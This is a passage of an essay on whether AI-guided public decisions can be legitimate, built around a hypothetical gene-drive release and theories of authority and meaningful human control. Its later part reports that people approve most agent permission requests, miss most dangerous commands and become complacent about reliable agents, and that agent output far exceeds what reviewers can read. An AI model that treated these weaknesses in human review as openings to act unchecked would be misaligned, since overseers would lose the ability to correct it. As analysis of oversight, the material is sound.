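In 75 groups, one participant acted as mediator for a bonus and wrote a statement to compete with the machine's. Members preferred the machine's statement 56% of the time, but the human mediators were not professionals and members could not criticise their drafts. In the main experiments, groups became less evenly divided, with the gap between the shares of a group on either side of an issue growing by about eight percentage points. In one set of groups, the proportion in which everyone took the same side rose from 22.8% to 38.6%. Groups whose members only read and rated one another's opinions did not move closer to agreement.

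The statements reflected minority views as well as the majority view. Where opinions differed, the minority made up 29% of the group on average, and its views had a weight of 29% in the first statements. That weight rose to 36% after the criticisms.

Tessler and colleagues ran a further test in which members criticised the system's draft, but some of the new statements came from a version of the system that had not seen the criticisms. Members preferred the statements that took their criticisms into account. So even with everyone's opinions, the system had missed something that people could tell it when they saw its draft, though a better model might have missed less.

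The researchers also held a virtual citizens' assembly with 200 people chosen to represent the UK population. Support for making it easier for asylum seekers to enter the country rose from 39% to 51%, and support for reducing the number of prisoners rose from 60% to 75%. Views on Brexit did not change. The researchers found no sign that slanted statements had caused these shifts. But participants heard no expert testimony and the system did not check facts, so the new opinions were not necessarily better informed. A poll taken beforehand would have wrongly predicted the participants' majority view on asylum immediately after the discussion.

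*Computation and Deliberation*, in Communications of the ACM, accepts the statistics but argues that AI should support the human and relational side of deliberation. The experiment is compatible with this view, since people had the final vote on every statement.

Some people may not want even this much help from AI. In a 2025 experiment by Andreas Jungherr and Adrian Rauchfleisch, 1,850 Germans read about deliberation in which either AI or people did tasks such as moderating. Those who read about AI were less willing to take part and expected the discussion to be worse. However, they had only read about it, and Tessler's participants, who had tried deliberating with AI's help, mostly liked the results.

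### Simulated respondents

Other researchers have asked language models to answer in people's place. In "Generative Agent Simulations of 1,000 People" (2024), Joon Sung Park and colleagues gave a model the transcripts of two-hour interviews with 1,052 Americans, then had it answer a well-known social survey as each of them. The model matched the participants' answers 85% as well as the participants matched their own when they retook the survey two weeks later.

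In a broader test in 2025, Tianyi Peng, Olivier Toubia and colleagues built "digital twins" of Americans from their answers to a long series of questions, then ran 19 new studies on both the people and the twins. Across 164 outcomes, the correlation between a person's answers and their twin's averaged only about 0.2, where 1 would be a perfect match and 0 no relation. The twins also varied less than the people did. These figures and Park's measure different things, but asking about a new technology is more like running a new study than repeating a standard survey question, so the lower result is probably the better guide to how well twins would predict people's judgements of the gene drive.

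The twins were more accurate for people who were educated, well-off and politically moderate. This is a problem for a ministry that wants to predict the views of people in poor villages, about whom a model would probably have even less data.

The results also depend on how researchers set up the simulation. Jamie Cummins (2025) compared 252 setups and found that those that did well on one measure of accuracy often did badly on another. An official who tried several setups could easily settle on one that gave the answer she hoped for, perhaps without noticing she had done so.

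Predictions may be more useful as a supplement to people's answers than as a replacement for them. Jairo Gudiño, Umberto Grandi and César Hidalgo (2024) had Brazilians choose between policies from the 2022 presidential candidates' programmes, and trained language models on some of the choices. Combining a sample of people's choices with the models' predictions gave a more accurate picture of the whole group's preferences than the sample alone. This suggests that a ministry could survey some of a region's residents and use a model to estimate the preferences of the rest, but that it would still need the survey.

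### Consent that nobody gave

Suppose the models improve, and one predicts with 95% accuracy whether a community would agree to the release of gene-drive mosquitoes. It predicts that a certain village would agree, so the ministry releases the mosquitoes without asking the villagers.

A model can be 95% accurate and still miss half of the objections, which are the main reason for asking people. If 90 of 100 villages would agree and 10 would refuse, a model that predicted agreement for all of the 90 and for five of the 10 would be correct for 95 villages.

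Even if the model is never wrong and the village gets the outcome it would have chosen, the villagers have not consented, because consent is something people do. If I know that my neighbour would sell me her car for £5,000, I am still not entitled to take it and leave the money on her doorstep. That would take away her right to refuse, even if she would never have used it. The villagers might also have agreed only on conditions, such as a continued supply of bed nets. A perfect model could predict those conditions too, but the villagers would have no promise to hold the ministry to.

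Doctors sometimes act on predicted consent. When a patient is unconscious, they ask her relatives what she would have wanted. A 2006 review by David Shalowitz and colleagues found that relatives and other representatives predicted patients' choices correctly 68% of the time. A more accurate model would help such patients. But doctors rely on a prediction because they cannot ask the patient, whereas the villagers can be asked. Once the patient wakes up, her own answer replaces the prediction.

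Because mosquitoes travel, the ministry probably cannot get informed consent from every person in a region, and young children and people not yet born cannot give it at all. For these two groups, a good prediction may be the best evidence available of what they would accept, and the ministry would be foolish to ignore it. But it should treat the prediction as evidence about their interests, and could not truthfully report that they had agreed. Whether a government may go ahead without everyone's agreement, as governments often do, depends on what gives it authority.

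Yudkowsky himself would not let one person replace another's judgement with a prediction of it. He thinks people are too bad at extrapolating and too fond of interfering "for their own good", so if a friend has heard the argument and still disagrees, the friend's decision should stand. He makes an exception for a superintelligence, partly because he thinks it would not share these faults. Even then, if it predicted that people did not want a machine to predict them, it would have to stop. A ministry could likewise use its model to predict whether the villagers would accept a prediction in place of a vote, but it would be simpler to ask them.

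## Is guidance legitimate only if conscious human beings decide?

Asking the villagers is simpler than predicting their answers, but if 60 vote for the gene drive and 40 against, the 40 have not consented either. If they have to accept the release anyway, something must give the vote *authority* over them, meaning a right to make decisions that other people have a duty to respect. The main theories of authority hardly mention consciousness, so anyone who thinks only a conscious guide can be legitimate has to show that one of these theories depends on consciousness indirectly.

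*Legitimate Power, Illegitimate Automation* (2024) distinguishes legitimacy, which concerns whether a system should have power over people, from fairness, which concerns how it should use that power. Treating every village alike would not by itself give software the right to decide for any of them.

### Authority as a service

The theory most favourable to machines comes from the legal philosopher Joseph Raz. In *The Problem of Authority* (2006), he asks what could justify subjecting one's will to someone else's. His answer, the *service conception*, is that an authority has to help people do what they already have reason to do. It has two main conditions:

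1. People would act better on the reasons they already have by following the authority's directives than by trying to work out for themselves what those reasons require.
2. The matter is one where acting on the right reasons is more important than deciding for oneself.

Suppose a mother wants to protect her children from malaria. She could study insecticides, but she will probably do better by using the one the health ministry prescribes. Raz thinks the ministry's instruction should then replace her own judgement about which insecticide to use, because she would lose the benefit if she kept second-guessing it. Under the second condition, the ministry would have no authority to choose her husband, even if the marriage would be happy, because it is more important that she make that choice herself.

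Authority of this kind varies from person to person. Raz allowed that a government's rules on drug safety might not bind an expert pharmacologist, although its rules on other matters could.

A system that felt nothing could meet both conditions if its advice was good enough. However, Raz said in an earlier essay that a directive can bind people only if it is, or at least appears to be, *someone's view* of what they ought to do. A defender of the consciousness requirement could deny that such a system has views. This objection repeats the question of whether the system can judge, and on a functional account it can.

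The service conception fits the gene drive awkwardly. It explains why people should follow instructions, but a release changes the place where the villagers live and hardly instructs them to do anything. At most, the theory could give them a duty not to obstruct the release, but their complaint would be that the ministry had no right to do this to them.

Rondel (2012), in *Raz on Authority and Democracy*, objects that the service conception cannot fully explain the authority of democratic decisions, because that authority does not depend only on how sound the decisions tend to be. This seems right, since people who lose a fair vote plausibly have some reason to accept the result even if an expert would have chosen better.

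### "What makes you boss?"

In *Epistemic Proceduralism and Democratic Authority*, Estlund accepts that some political decisions are better than others and that some people know more about which are better, but he denies that this knowledge gives them any right to rule. He calls inferring such a right from expertise the *expert/boss fallacy*. In *Expert/Boss Fallacy* (Cato Unbound, 2006), part of a debate with the economist Bryan Caplan, he asked, "You might be correct, but what makes you boss?"

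The argument from expertise to authority needs a further principle connecting the two, and Estlund thinks all reasonable citizens must be able to accept any such principle. Some could reasonably doubt that economists or college graduates would rule better, for example because members of such a group might share a bias that outweighs the benefit of their knowledge.

Caplan answered in *The Bossy Majority* (Cato Unbound, 2006) that majorities boss people too, and that if it is arrogant to boss people because one knows better, it must be more arrogant to do it without knowing better. Estlund replied in *On Bosses* (Cato Unbound, 2006) that his question was not rhetorical and that there can be legitimate bosses. In his theory, democracy has authority because reasonable people can accept it as a procedure and because it tends to do better than chance. It also avoids ranking some citizens above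 others.

Mulligan argues that the same test would rule out democracy and every other plausible arrangement, since somebody could object to any of them. Estlund can reply that only unequal power needs a special justification. That is plausible, but it assumes that equality is the right starting point.

In his critique *Estlund on Epistocracy*, Kasper Lippert-Rasmussen argues that Estlund may also have failed to rule out some forms of expert rule. He offers a different reason for caution, which is that the available options can depend on who chooses. Villagers who helped plan a release might agree to report dead bats and keep using bed nets, while villagers who had it imposed on them might not. A fairly good option available when villagers help plan the release could therefore be better than the best option available when it is imposed.

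Even if the service conception is correct, expertise may not give someone authority. Daniel Viehoff argues in *Authority and Expertise* (2016) that an expert's directives help people only if they can follow the directives more reliably than they can follow their own reasons. If the villagers find it as hard to identify the best ecologist as to assess the gene drive, they gain nothing by deferring to her. Different villagers may also have reason to trust different ecologists, in which case no ecologist has authority over the whole village.

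All of this applies equally to a brilliant person and a brilliant machine. But consciousness could matter to Estlund's theory because some citizens may object to being ruled by something that cannot feel. If that objection is reasonable, the machine lacks authority over them, even if its lack of feeling makes no difference to its decisions.

### Freedom under a kindly master

Philip Pettit, who worked with List on group agency, starts from freedom. In *Republicanism* (1997), he considers a slave whose master is kind and never interferes with him. Pettit thinks the slave is still not free, because the master could interfere whenever he liked. He defines freedom as *non-domination*, which means not being exposed to power that one cannot check.

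Governments interfere with everybody, but on this view they need not dominate anybody if citizens share control over them through elections, courts and protest. In *On the People's Terms* (2012), Pettit suggests a rough test: people who lose a public decision should be able to see the result as bad luck and not as the work of a hostile will.

Software that always chose well but that nobody could overrule would be like the kindly master. Giving it feelings would not make the villagers freer, since they still couldn't stop it. A wise and compassionate human with the same power would dominate them too.

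Pettit thinks only agents can dominate people, so a drought limits what people can do but does not dominate them. If the software is not an agent, the people who own it and can alter it hold the unchecked power. That is a reason to support the public debate about developers' values that Pope Leo calls for.

### Rules that nobody can follow

Citizens could keep the power to overrule software and still be unable to use it sensibly. Danaher, in *The Threat of Algocracy* (2016), calls a system of government an *algocracy* if algorithms organise the information behind public decisions and so limit what people can do within it. He is not describing machines that seize power. His argument is:

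1. Legitimate procedures must let people take part in them and understand them.
2. Increasing reliance on algorithms limits how far people can do either.
3. So increasing reliance on algorithms threatens legitimacy.

Danaher compares this to Amazon warehouses where a program assigns each item to whatever shelf has room. The workers understand the purpose of the system, but they cannot find anything without the program because no human could keep track of where everything is. He fears that public decisions could gradually come to depend on programs in the same way, as useful ones are adopted one by one.

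Danaher thinks that treating people as equals means letting them examine the factors behind a decision that coerces them. They do not need to know every detail, but in his view they need more than a general idea of what a program does, such as picking out likely tax evaders. He expects this examination to be difficult because companies and agencies keep their programs secret, people often cannot tell why a program that learns from data gave a certain answer, and programmers build each new algorithm on top of many others.

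Even so, Danaher does not want governments to give up algorithms. He thinks legitimacy depends on results as well as procedures. A program might catch tax evaders whom an understaffed agency would miss, and it might be less biased against minorities than officials are.

*The root of algocratic illegitimacy* (2025) raises a different objection, that opacity makes a government illegitimate only when it leads to violations of the public's rights or of obligations to the public, and algorithms do not seem to have such obligations. Critics of algocracy would therefore need another argument. But a ministry that relies on an algorithm does have obligations, including to explain its decisions. If it cannot explain why it released the mosquitoes, the villagers can still complain about the ministry.

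Danaher's argument does not require a conscious decision-maker. He points out that human experts may also know things they cannot explain, like the entomologist who sees that a site is unsuitable before she can say why. A program whose reasons the villagers could follow and challenge would meet this standard better than she would.

### Who answers when it goes wrong?

In "The Responsibility Gap" (2004), Andreas Matthias argues that people are responsible for what a machine does only if they have enough control over it. Some machines keep learning after they leave the factory, so neither the manufacturer nor the operator can predict what they will do. If such a machine harms someone, it may be unfair to hold anyone responsible.

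Robert Sparrow applied a similar argument to weapons in "Killer Robots" (2007). He imagines an autonomous aircraft that deliberately bombs soldiers who have clearly surrendered. The programmers could not have foreseen this, the commanding officer did not order it, and nobody can punish the aircraft because it cannot suffer. Sparrow concludes that using such weapons would be unethical, because somebody must be answerable for deaths in war.

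The same reasoning gives the most direct argument from legitimacy to consciousness:

1. A public decision is legitimate only if people can hold someone to account for it.
2. People can hold someone to account only if that someone can suffer or feel guilt.
3. Only a conscious being can suffer or feel guilt.
4. So a public decision is legitimate only if a conscious being answers for it.

Premise 2 is the weakest. Holding someone to account can also mean demanding an explanation, making them pay or removing them from power, and courts do some of this to companies every day. Under a 1972 treaty, a country that launches a spacecraft must pay for any damage the spacecraft does on the ground, even if nobody was at fault or feels guilty. After a Soviet satellite with a nuclear reactor broke up over northern Canada in 1978, the Soviet Union paid Canada three million Canadian dollars, about half of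 what Canada had asked for.

Governments could treat gene drives similarly. A biosafety agreement in force since 2018 already requires its members to make whoever controls a modified organism respond to damage it does to biodiversity. Compensation cannot reverse an extinction, however.

Liability also has to stay with people and firms that can pay. Zhou, Dai and colleagues (2025), in *A Human-Centric Framework for Debating the Ethics of AI Consciousness Under Uncertainty*, warn that if a court granted legal personhood to an AI system that seemed conscious, companies might shift their liability onto it. They might design systems to seem conscious for this purpose. Belief in machine consciousness could then leave victims with nobody to sue.

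Matthias's worry about fairness remains, because it may seem harsh to blame a minister for a verdict she could not have predicted. But if she knew she could not predict the system and chose to rely on it anyway, she can fairly be held responsible for that choice.

Even if all the premises were true, they would support at most the Vatican's demand that someone answer for each decision, which leaves open who should make the decision. Some victims would also want remorse, and Semler points out that a company that spills oil cannot feel it. But that desire seems to have little to do with authority. A law still binds voters even if the legislators who passed it feel no remorse about its effects.

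### A right to a human decision

Some courts and legislatures have acted on the view that machines alone should not make certain decisions. European data protection law gives people a right not to be subject to decisions based "solely on automated processing" if those decisions significantly affect them. In 2016, the Wisconsin Supreme Court held that a computer-generated risk score could not be the determining factor in whether an offender could be safely supervised in the community.

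In *A Right to a Human Decision*, Huq (2020) considers whether a general right to have a human decide can be justified by the accuracy of decisions, people's interest in taking part and giving reasons, the state's duty to treat each case individually and on reasoned grounds, or the wider effects on society. He concludes that none of these justifies it.

The evidence often suggests that machines are more accurate than people at tasks both can do. Huq cites a study of domestic violence cases in which 20% of the defendants whom judges released reoffended. The researchers estimated that decisions based on a machine's predictions could have halved this figure.

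In his argument about participation, Huq notes that American defendants usually exercise their constitutional right to a lawyer by letting the lawyer speak for them. He infers that the law protects their choice of representative more than their personal involvement. He proposes a right, enforceable in court, to a "well-calibrated machine decision" instead of a human one.

One of Huq's own examples shows what this leaves out. In 2018, under pressure from residents, the city of Flint, Michigan, stopped using a program that was very good at locating dangerous water pipes. Human decisions replaced the program, and the city found far fewer bad pipes. This was a mistake if accuracy is all that matters, but the residents had good reason to distrust any choice they could not check, because officials had earlier assured them that their contaminated water was safe. A more open program or a human inspector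 they trusted might have satisfied them.

Huq limits his argument in ways that matter for the gene drive. He is concerned with the kind of decision the state makes about many individuals, with enough past cases to learn from. He also grants that someone might legitimately complain if a machine settled a question of normative reasoning, because that would be the wrong method for the task. Finally, he says he has no complete theory of the state's legitimacy, and so no complete answer to people who think it depends on citizens' personal participation.

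Shany (2023) evaluates the proposed right by the criteria people have used to justify new human rights: moral claims, an analysis of the problem and broad political support. A right to a human decision could do well on these even if Huq is correct that no single principle supports it. But political support can change. The Regulatory Review's *A Right to a Better Decision* suggests that the public may eventually stop preferring human decisions and demand decisions by AI instead.

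### A judge who could be in your place

In "Moral Agents Unlike Us", Semler uses particular jobs to show when people should prefer a human to an unfeeling machine that judges just as well. She thinks it rarely matters whether a mechanic is human, though a mechanic might have to decide whether a customer with a sick cat can jump the queue. It does matter for a military commander, who may send a soldier to her death. Soldiers need a sense of solidarity, and people expect a commander to feel how grave such an order is.

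Her third example, a juror, has the most to do with legitimacy. Semler draws on Kiel Brennan-Marquez and Stephen Henderson, who argue that in a democracy some decisions should come from people to whom the same rules apply. A juror could one day be the defendant, but a machine without experience could not, in any sense that matters. On Semler's assumptions, it has no welfare and nobody can wrong it, even by reprogramming it for something it had not done.

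The most promising argument connecting consciousness with legitimacy seems to have two premises. The first is that only those who live under a decision may make it, and the second is that only a being with experience can really live under a decision. Together they imply that only a being with experience may decide. The second premise is at least plausible, although Semler acknowledges that some philosophers think a being could matter morally without being conscious.

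The first premise is harder to accept. Judges without children decide custody cases, and arbitrators settle disputes between companies they have never worked for. Semler does not apply the principle to every decision. She argues only that people have reason to prefer a human in some roles, which may not amount to a right. She also allows that the answer may sometimes depend on what the person affected wants. For instance, a patient who cares only about sound moral judgement might reasonably choose an unfeeling doctor. Villagers could also choose an unfeeling adviser, but the majority would then be choosing for neighbours who wanted a human.

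Semler considers the objection that a jury delivers a verdict even though the jury as a group is probably not conscious. She answers that its members are conscious, and that this is enough. A ministry could say the same about a decision in which software did most of the work and officials gave the final approval.

In *Moral Patiency Partially Grounds Moral Agency*, Behdadi treats moral agents as beings that take part in practices of praise and blame, and argues that there is some reason to include every being that can be wronged in these practices. This supports including beings that feel, but it doesn't show that a being that feels nothing must be excluded.

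### Dignity instead of consciousness

A defender of human guidance might prefer not to rely on consciousness at all. Meghan Sullivan (2026), a philosopher at the University of Notre Dame, offers a Catholic response to current disputes about AI in *Dignity vs. consciousness*, published in the Jesuit magazine *America* on 12 November. She holds that human minds do more than process information, because they also grasp truth, goodness and beauty, which she regards as objective features of reality.

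Elsewhere, Sullivan has argued for putting human life ahead of technocratic thinking, Commonweal reports. Patheos' *AI and Human Dignity* summarises a lecture in which she explained the Christian view that all human beings have inherent worth because God created them in his image.

Dignity of this kind does not depend on what someone is experiencing. A villager in a coma from malaria has it as fully as the minister does. It therefore gives everyone a claim to be considered in the decision, including people who cannot deliberate about it, but it does not by itself give anyone a right to decide. The comatose villager should not vote on the gene drive, and the minister's own dignity would not make her legitimate if she ignored the villagers.

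Sullivan's point about grasping goodness could be a stronger argument, since it may seem that only a being that grasps what is good should choose the ends of technology. But this would be an argument about who can judge well, and Estlund's question would still apply to anyone who can.

Secular readers may also ask what "dignity" means. Huq refuses to rest his argument on the word because people use it so loosely. He cites a survey that found US Supreme Court justices using it in five senses. The most relevant sense here may be equal standing, which means that nobody's interests count for less and nobody is someone else's to command. Dignity in that sense supports Estlund's and Pettit's conclusions and constrains human rulers as much as machines.

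### Three ways to decide on the gene drive

Three imaginary cases help show which of these properties matters. In the first, the world's best malaria ecologist decides. She is human, conscious and wise, but she lives on another continent and nobody in the region appointed her. In the second, the country holds a referendum, and most citizens vote as their families always have, without thinking about mosquitoes. In the third, citizens who have considered the question vote to let a reliable system decide. The system feels nothing, but it publishes its reasons, and parliament can overrule it at any time before the release.

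| Theory | The wise outsider | Citizens who vote from habit | The authorised system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raz: authority is a service | Yes, if people can tell that they would do better by following her | Probably not, since the result is no better guide than their own judgement | Yes, if it is recognisably reliable; the referendum adds little |
| Estlund: reasonable people must be able to accept the procedure | No, because expertise does not make her boss | Yes, if such votes still tend to do better than chance | Probably, because its authority comes from the citizens |
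| Pettit: no unchecked power | No, because nobody can check her | Yes, if those who lose can contest the result | Yes, as long as parliament really could overrule it |
| Danaher: people must take part and understand | No, because they take no part | Doubtful, because they take part without understanding | Yes, if they can follow and challenge its reasons |
| Sparrow: someone must answer for harm | Yes, if a court can reach her | Doubtful, because the ballot is secret and millions share the blame | Only if ministers or the developer accept responsibility |

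These verdicts are applications of the theories, and the theorists might disagree with some of them. Raz's theory is the only one that could let the outsider decide because of her wisdom, and it would let an equally wise machine decide for the same reason. The habitual voters are all conscious human beings, yet their vote raises some problems under three of the theories. Under Sparrow's principle, it even creates a responsibility gap, even though no machine is involved.

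If the ecologist were replaced with a zombie that decides exactly as she would, the first four theories would give the same answers as before, and only Sparrow's would change. If the authorised system had feelings, again only Sparrow's answer would change, because the system could then be punished. Making the system human as well would not change any of the answers further.

Suppose the ecologist moves to the village and will live with the result. On Estlund's and Pettit's views, she is then entitled to the same say as her neighbours, but not to decide alone. If she instead stays abroad and the villagers appoint her to decide, on terms that let them dismiss her, then on both views her authority is probably legitimate. The governed therefore have to authorise the decision-maker and keep control over it, but the decision-maker does not have to be one of them.

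Finally, suppose nobody in the region could feel anything. If Semler's assumption about moral status is correct, malaria would then not matter morally, and the ministry would owe nobody a justification. Consciousness therefore seems to matter to legitimacy mainly in the people a decision affects. It is not sufficient for a vote, though. Bats presumably feel hunger, which should count for something, but they cannot vote.

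The authorised system passes most of the tests only because parliament can overrule it, which parliament can no longer do once the mosquitoes are released. A sensible law would therefore impose a delay between the system's verdict and the release, long enough for people to read its reasons and for parliament to vote. Even that would protect only the citizens of one country. If the mosquitoes can fly across the border, they could affect people who authorised neither the system nor the citizens who held the referendum.

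## How much must people do for their judgement to count as guidance?

A person can approve a decision without guiding it. Suppose the authorised system sends parliament its verdict on the gene drive with 4,000 pages of reasons, and the members approve it the same afternoon. The members are all conscious humans who could have voted no. But if they would have approved the opposite verdict just as quickly, their judgement had no influence on what happened to the mosquitoes. Anyone who wants people to guide technology therefore has to say what those people must do besides approve decisions.

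### Tracking and tracing

The best-known answer comes from the debate about autonomous weapons. Campaigners and governments demanded *meaningful human control* over the use of force, but nobody had a detailed account of what the phrase meant. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven tried to give one in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (2018). They argue that it is not enough to have a person "in the loop", meaning placed where she could intervene in the process. For example, someone whose whole job is to press a button when a light comes on is in the loop, but she knows too little to control anything.

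They start from Fischer and Ravizza's theory, in which a person controls an action if the process behind it responds to reasons and is her own. They then treat the people and the machine together as one process, and propose two necessary conditions:

1. *Tracking*: the system responds to the moral reasons of the relevant people, and to the facts that bear on those reasons.
2. *Tracing*: at least one person who designed or uses the system is in a position to understand what it can do and what effects it may have, and also to understand that others may fairly blame her for them.

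Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven borrow the idea of tracking from the philosopher Robert Nozick. A thermometer tracks the temperature because its reading would be different if the temperature were different. They contrast this with a program that learned to tell wolves from huskies in photographs. It did very well, but only because most of the wolves were standing in snow, and it would have labelled a husky in snow a wolf. Software that advised delay whenever a file mentioned bats might likewise match the ministry's decisions for years without tracking the ministry's reasons.

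Tracking is a functional condition, concerning how the system's behaviour would change if people's reasons or the facts changed. An examiner can test it by varying those reasons or facts, much as she would test Hills's six abilities. Tracking does not depend on anyone's felt experience. The reasons must be human, but only because the theory is about human control.

The reasons can belong to someone other than the operator. A self-driving car should follow the traffic rules that legislators made, even when its passenger is in a hurry. The reasons can also be bad. If a commander knowingly uses an indiscriminate weapon for an unlawful attack, the weapon is under her control, which is why she is guilty. A technology could therefore satisfy both conditions and still go in a terrible direction.

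The standard example of tracing is a drunk driver. He can't control the car properly when he crashes, but his responsibility traces back to his decision to drink. For machines, Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven require that the same person understand both what the machine can do and their own responsibility for its effects. They imagine programmers who know a weapon's limits but assume that the commander will answer for its use. The commander accepts this responsibility but has had too little training and overestimates the weapon. Nobody meets the tracing condition, even though everyone meant well.

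On this theory, when the official approves her fortieth permit without reading it, her signature has no bearing on whether the release is under human control. That depends on whether the software tracks the reasons of the people who should decide, and whether an ecologist at the ministry understands the software and knows that she will have to answer for it. This seems right, but the theory doesn't set a threshold for how responsive a system must be, and it leaves open whose reasons are relevant, which is much of the dispute over the gene drive.

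Once released, a low-threshold drive can meet only the tracing condition, since it no longer responds to anyone's reasons.

### What European law requires

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation, which has applied since 2018, gives people in Europe a right against purely automated decisions. It makes exceptions for decisions that a contract requires, that a law authorises, or that the person has explicitly consented to. Even when a company relies on a contract or consent, the person can give her side of the case, contest the result and demand that a human intervene.

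A company might try to avoid Article 22 by having an employee sign every decision. European regulators have said that a token review does not count, and that the reviewer needs the authority and competence to change the outcome. In 2023 the EU's Court of Justice ruled in a case about SCHUFA, a German agency that scores people's creditworthiness. The court held that producing a score is itself an automated decision if lenders "draw strongly" on it, even when it is the bank that formally refuses the loan. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed loosening the wording of Article 22, but the right remains in force.

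Article 14 of the EU's AI Act covers "high-risk" systems, such as those that employers use for hiring or police use to assess evidence. Developers must build these systems so that the people overseeing them can understand their limits, notice when they go wrong, avoid trusting them too much, overrule them and stop them. If a system identifies someone from a face in a crowd, two people must normally confirm the match separately before anyone acts on it. Another article requires the organisation using the system to assign oversight to people with suitable training and authority. These duties resemble the tracing condition, but the Act splits them between the developer and the user, so neither could end up with all the understanding that the condition requires of one person.

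Under the original AI Act, these duties were to apply from August 2026. In May 2026, negotiators for the European Parliament and the member states agreed to postpone them to December 2027 for most high-risk uses, and to August 2028 for AI built into products such as medical devices. On that timetable, nobody has to comply with Article 14 in December 2026.

Both articles mainly cover the use of finished systems and hardly apply to decisions about the direction of technology. Releasing a gene drive is not a decision about one person's data, and advice on mosquitoes is not on the AI Act's list of high-risk uses. The Act also exempts most AI research and development done before a system reaches the market. A bank will have to arrange human oversight of a program that scores loan applicants, but Article 14 does not require such oversight for agents that help a company build its next model.

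### Does human review work?

In "The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms" (2022), Ben Green examined 41 such policies and concluded that people mostly cannot do what the policies expect of them. They tend to defer to an algorithm when it is wrong, and they often make decisions worse or less fair when they overrule it. For example, the economist Alex Albright found that judges in Kentucky overruled recommendations for lenient bail more often for Black defendants than for white defendants with similar risk scores.

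Green also thinks these policies do harm, because a government that promises human review can more easily adopt a faulty algorithm and can blame the reviewer when the algorithm fails. He would require an agency to show evidence in advance that its reviewers can catch the errors they are supposed to catch, and then to submit its plan for public approval.

In "When Combinations of Humans and AI Are Useful", Michelle Vaccaro, Abdullah Almaatouq and Thomas Malone (2024) combined the results of 106 experiments to measure how well people and AI make decisions together. The experiments were published between January 2020 and June 2023, so the AI systems were much weaker than current ones. On average, people working with AI did 0.64 standard deviations better than people alone, but 0.23 worse than whichever of the two was better alone. In one experiment on fake hotel reviews, people were right 55%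 of the time, the AI 73%, and the two together 69%.

The result depended on whether people or the AI performed better alone. Where people did, the combination beat people alone by 0.46 standard deviations. Where the AI did, adding a person lowered performance by 0.54 standard deviations. One explanation is that a person has to be good at a task to know when to overrule a machine. If so, a reviewer who does the same task as the machine will become less useful as machines improve.

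Those experiments mostly measured average performance on tasks with known answers. A reviewer could lower the average slightly and still be worth having if she stopped a rare disaster. A trial by Anthropic is closer to this case. Its programming agent, Claude Code, can prompt the user for permission before it runs a command. Unless' *Approval is not oversight* reports that Anthropic tested 1,053 paid users, who approved 97% of the requests. That figure alone proves little, since most requests were presumably harmless. But people caught only 13.6% of the dangerous commands, while an automated check caught 89%. The check blocked 800 commands that a person had approved, and people blocked six that the check would have allowed.

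Anthropic published these figures when it made the automated check the default, so it had a reason to present them favourably. Even so, the gap is so large that approving each command is hard to recommend as a safeguard. *Unless* argues that people learn to clear a queue of requests, and proposes instead that somebody set a boundary in advance and that software enforce it.

Reviewers may also lose the skill they need. A 2025 study in *The Lancet Gastroenterology & Hepatology* followed experienced doctors in Poland who began using AI to spot growths during colonoscopies. They found precancerous growths in 28.4% of colonoscopies before AI was introduced, and in 22.4% of those they did without it afterwards. The study compared two periods and did not assign doctors at random, so something else may have caused the drop, but it is a reason for caution about any plan in which people take over when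 the machine fails.

Better machines can make the reviewer's job harder in another way. In *The Oversight Fallacy*, Passi and Singh (2026) argue that people become complacent about an agent that nearly always works, and so miss its failures. They draw on fieldwork in a computational biology laboratory that tests AI agents. They think a reviewer can intervene usefully only if she knows what the agent can do, can see what it is doing and has real control over it, and that a reviewer with a pause button but none of these mainly serves to take the blame.

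### Reading the work of 10,000 agents

AI research is currently the hardest test of human guidance, because the agents people supervise are helping to build the next generation of agents. In October 2026, OpenAI's agents completed an estimated 46% of the two-to-four-hour tasks they were given without help, up from 23% in March, where task length is the time a person would need. For tasks of four to eight hours, the figure rose from 13% to 35%. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) reports a success rate of 79% for watching training runs for problems but 25% for writing the code that serves models to users. OpenAI warns that its researchers may have changed what they delegate, so the rise does not measure ability alone.

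OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), published in September, reports that over half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks in the previous six months still needed at least one human intervention. But agents already do too much work for anyone to follow closely. In October, they ran for an average of 5.7 eight-hour workdays per researcher per day, according to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026). A researcher who spent her whole workday reviewing this work would have about ten minutes for each hour of it.

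An extreme case is the solution that OpenAI published on 8 September 2026 to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about whether the equations of fluid flow can break down. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) describes a group of about 10,000 agents that found the proof about 88 hours after the first agents started. That makes at most 880,000 agent-hours, since some agents joined partway through. Suppose a reviewer spent one minute on each:

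- 880,000 minutes is about 14,700 hours.
- At 2,000 working hours a year, this is a little over seven years.

One minute per agent-hour would not be enough either. The agents produced about 130 billion tokens, or short pieces of text, on this problem. If a token is about three-quarters of a word, that is at least 110,000 words per agent-hour, the length of a long novel. A person reads perhaps 250 words a minute, so the reviewer would need more than 3,000 working years to read everything.

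Nobody had to read the agents' proof, because it also exists in Lean, a language in which a computer can check that every step follows. Another AI model took 17 hours to put the proof into Lean and verify it. *The part of Navier-Stokes no one is talking about* (2026) estimates that people would have needed 132,800 hours to do this by hand. The Next Web's *OpenAI publishes its Navier-Stokes proof* (2026) points out that anyone can run the check, so nobody has to take OpenAI's word for the mathematics. People still have to confirm that the statement in Lean matches the question mathematicians were asking, but the statement is far shorter than the proof.

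OpenAI's researchers did make choices. They picked the problems, and set some groups of agents to prove that solutions to the equations always stay smooth and others to prove that they can break down. After about 100 agents solved a related problem about fluids without viscosity, the researchers judged Navier–Stokes the most promising target and moved agents to it from other problems. They later had an AI tool collect the groups' best insights and passed these on to the agents.

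This looks like a fair case of tracking, since the agents' work changed when the researchers' reasons did. Tracing is less clear, because the researchers did not fully know what the system could do. The model was still in training, and OpenAI says the agents "surprised us" by solving the earlier problem. The researchers also could not answer every question about where the proof came from. The mathematician Tristan Buckmaster had used OpenAI's products while working on a related problem. The company says nobody looked at this work, but it cannot rule out that anonymised data from such use helped improve its models.

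These gaps did little damage to the mathematical result, because the Lean check does not depend on how anyone found the proof. No equivalent check exists for a decision about a gene drive. A program can check that a simulation of bat numbers ran correctly, but not whether the predicted loss is serious. Even if 10,000 agents spent 88 hours on the ministry's decision, somebody would still have to judge their conclusion.

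### Steps, limits and the power to stop

People can therefore guide agents at roughly three levels, which require them to understand different things.

| What people decide | What they need to understand | What they lose compared with the level above |
|---|---|---|
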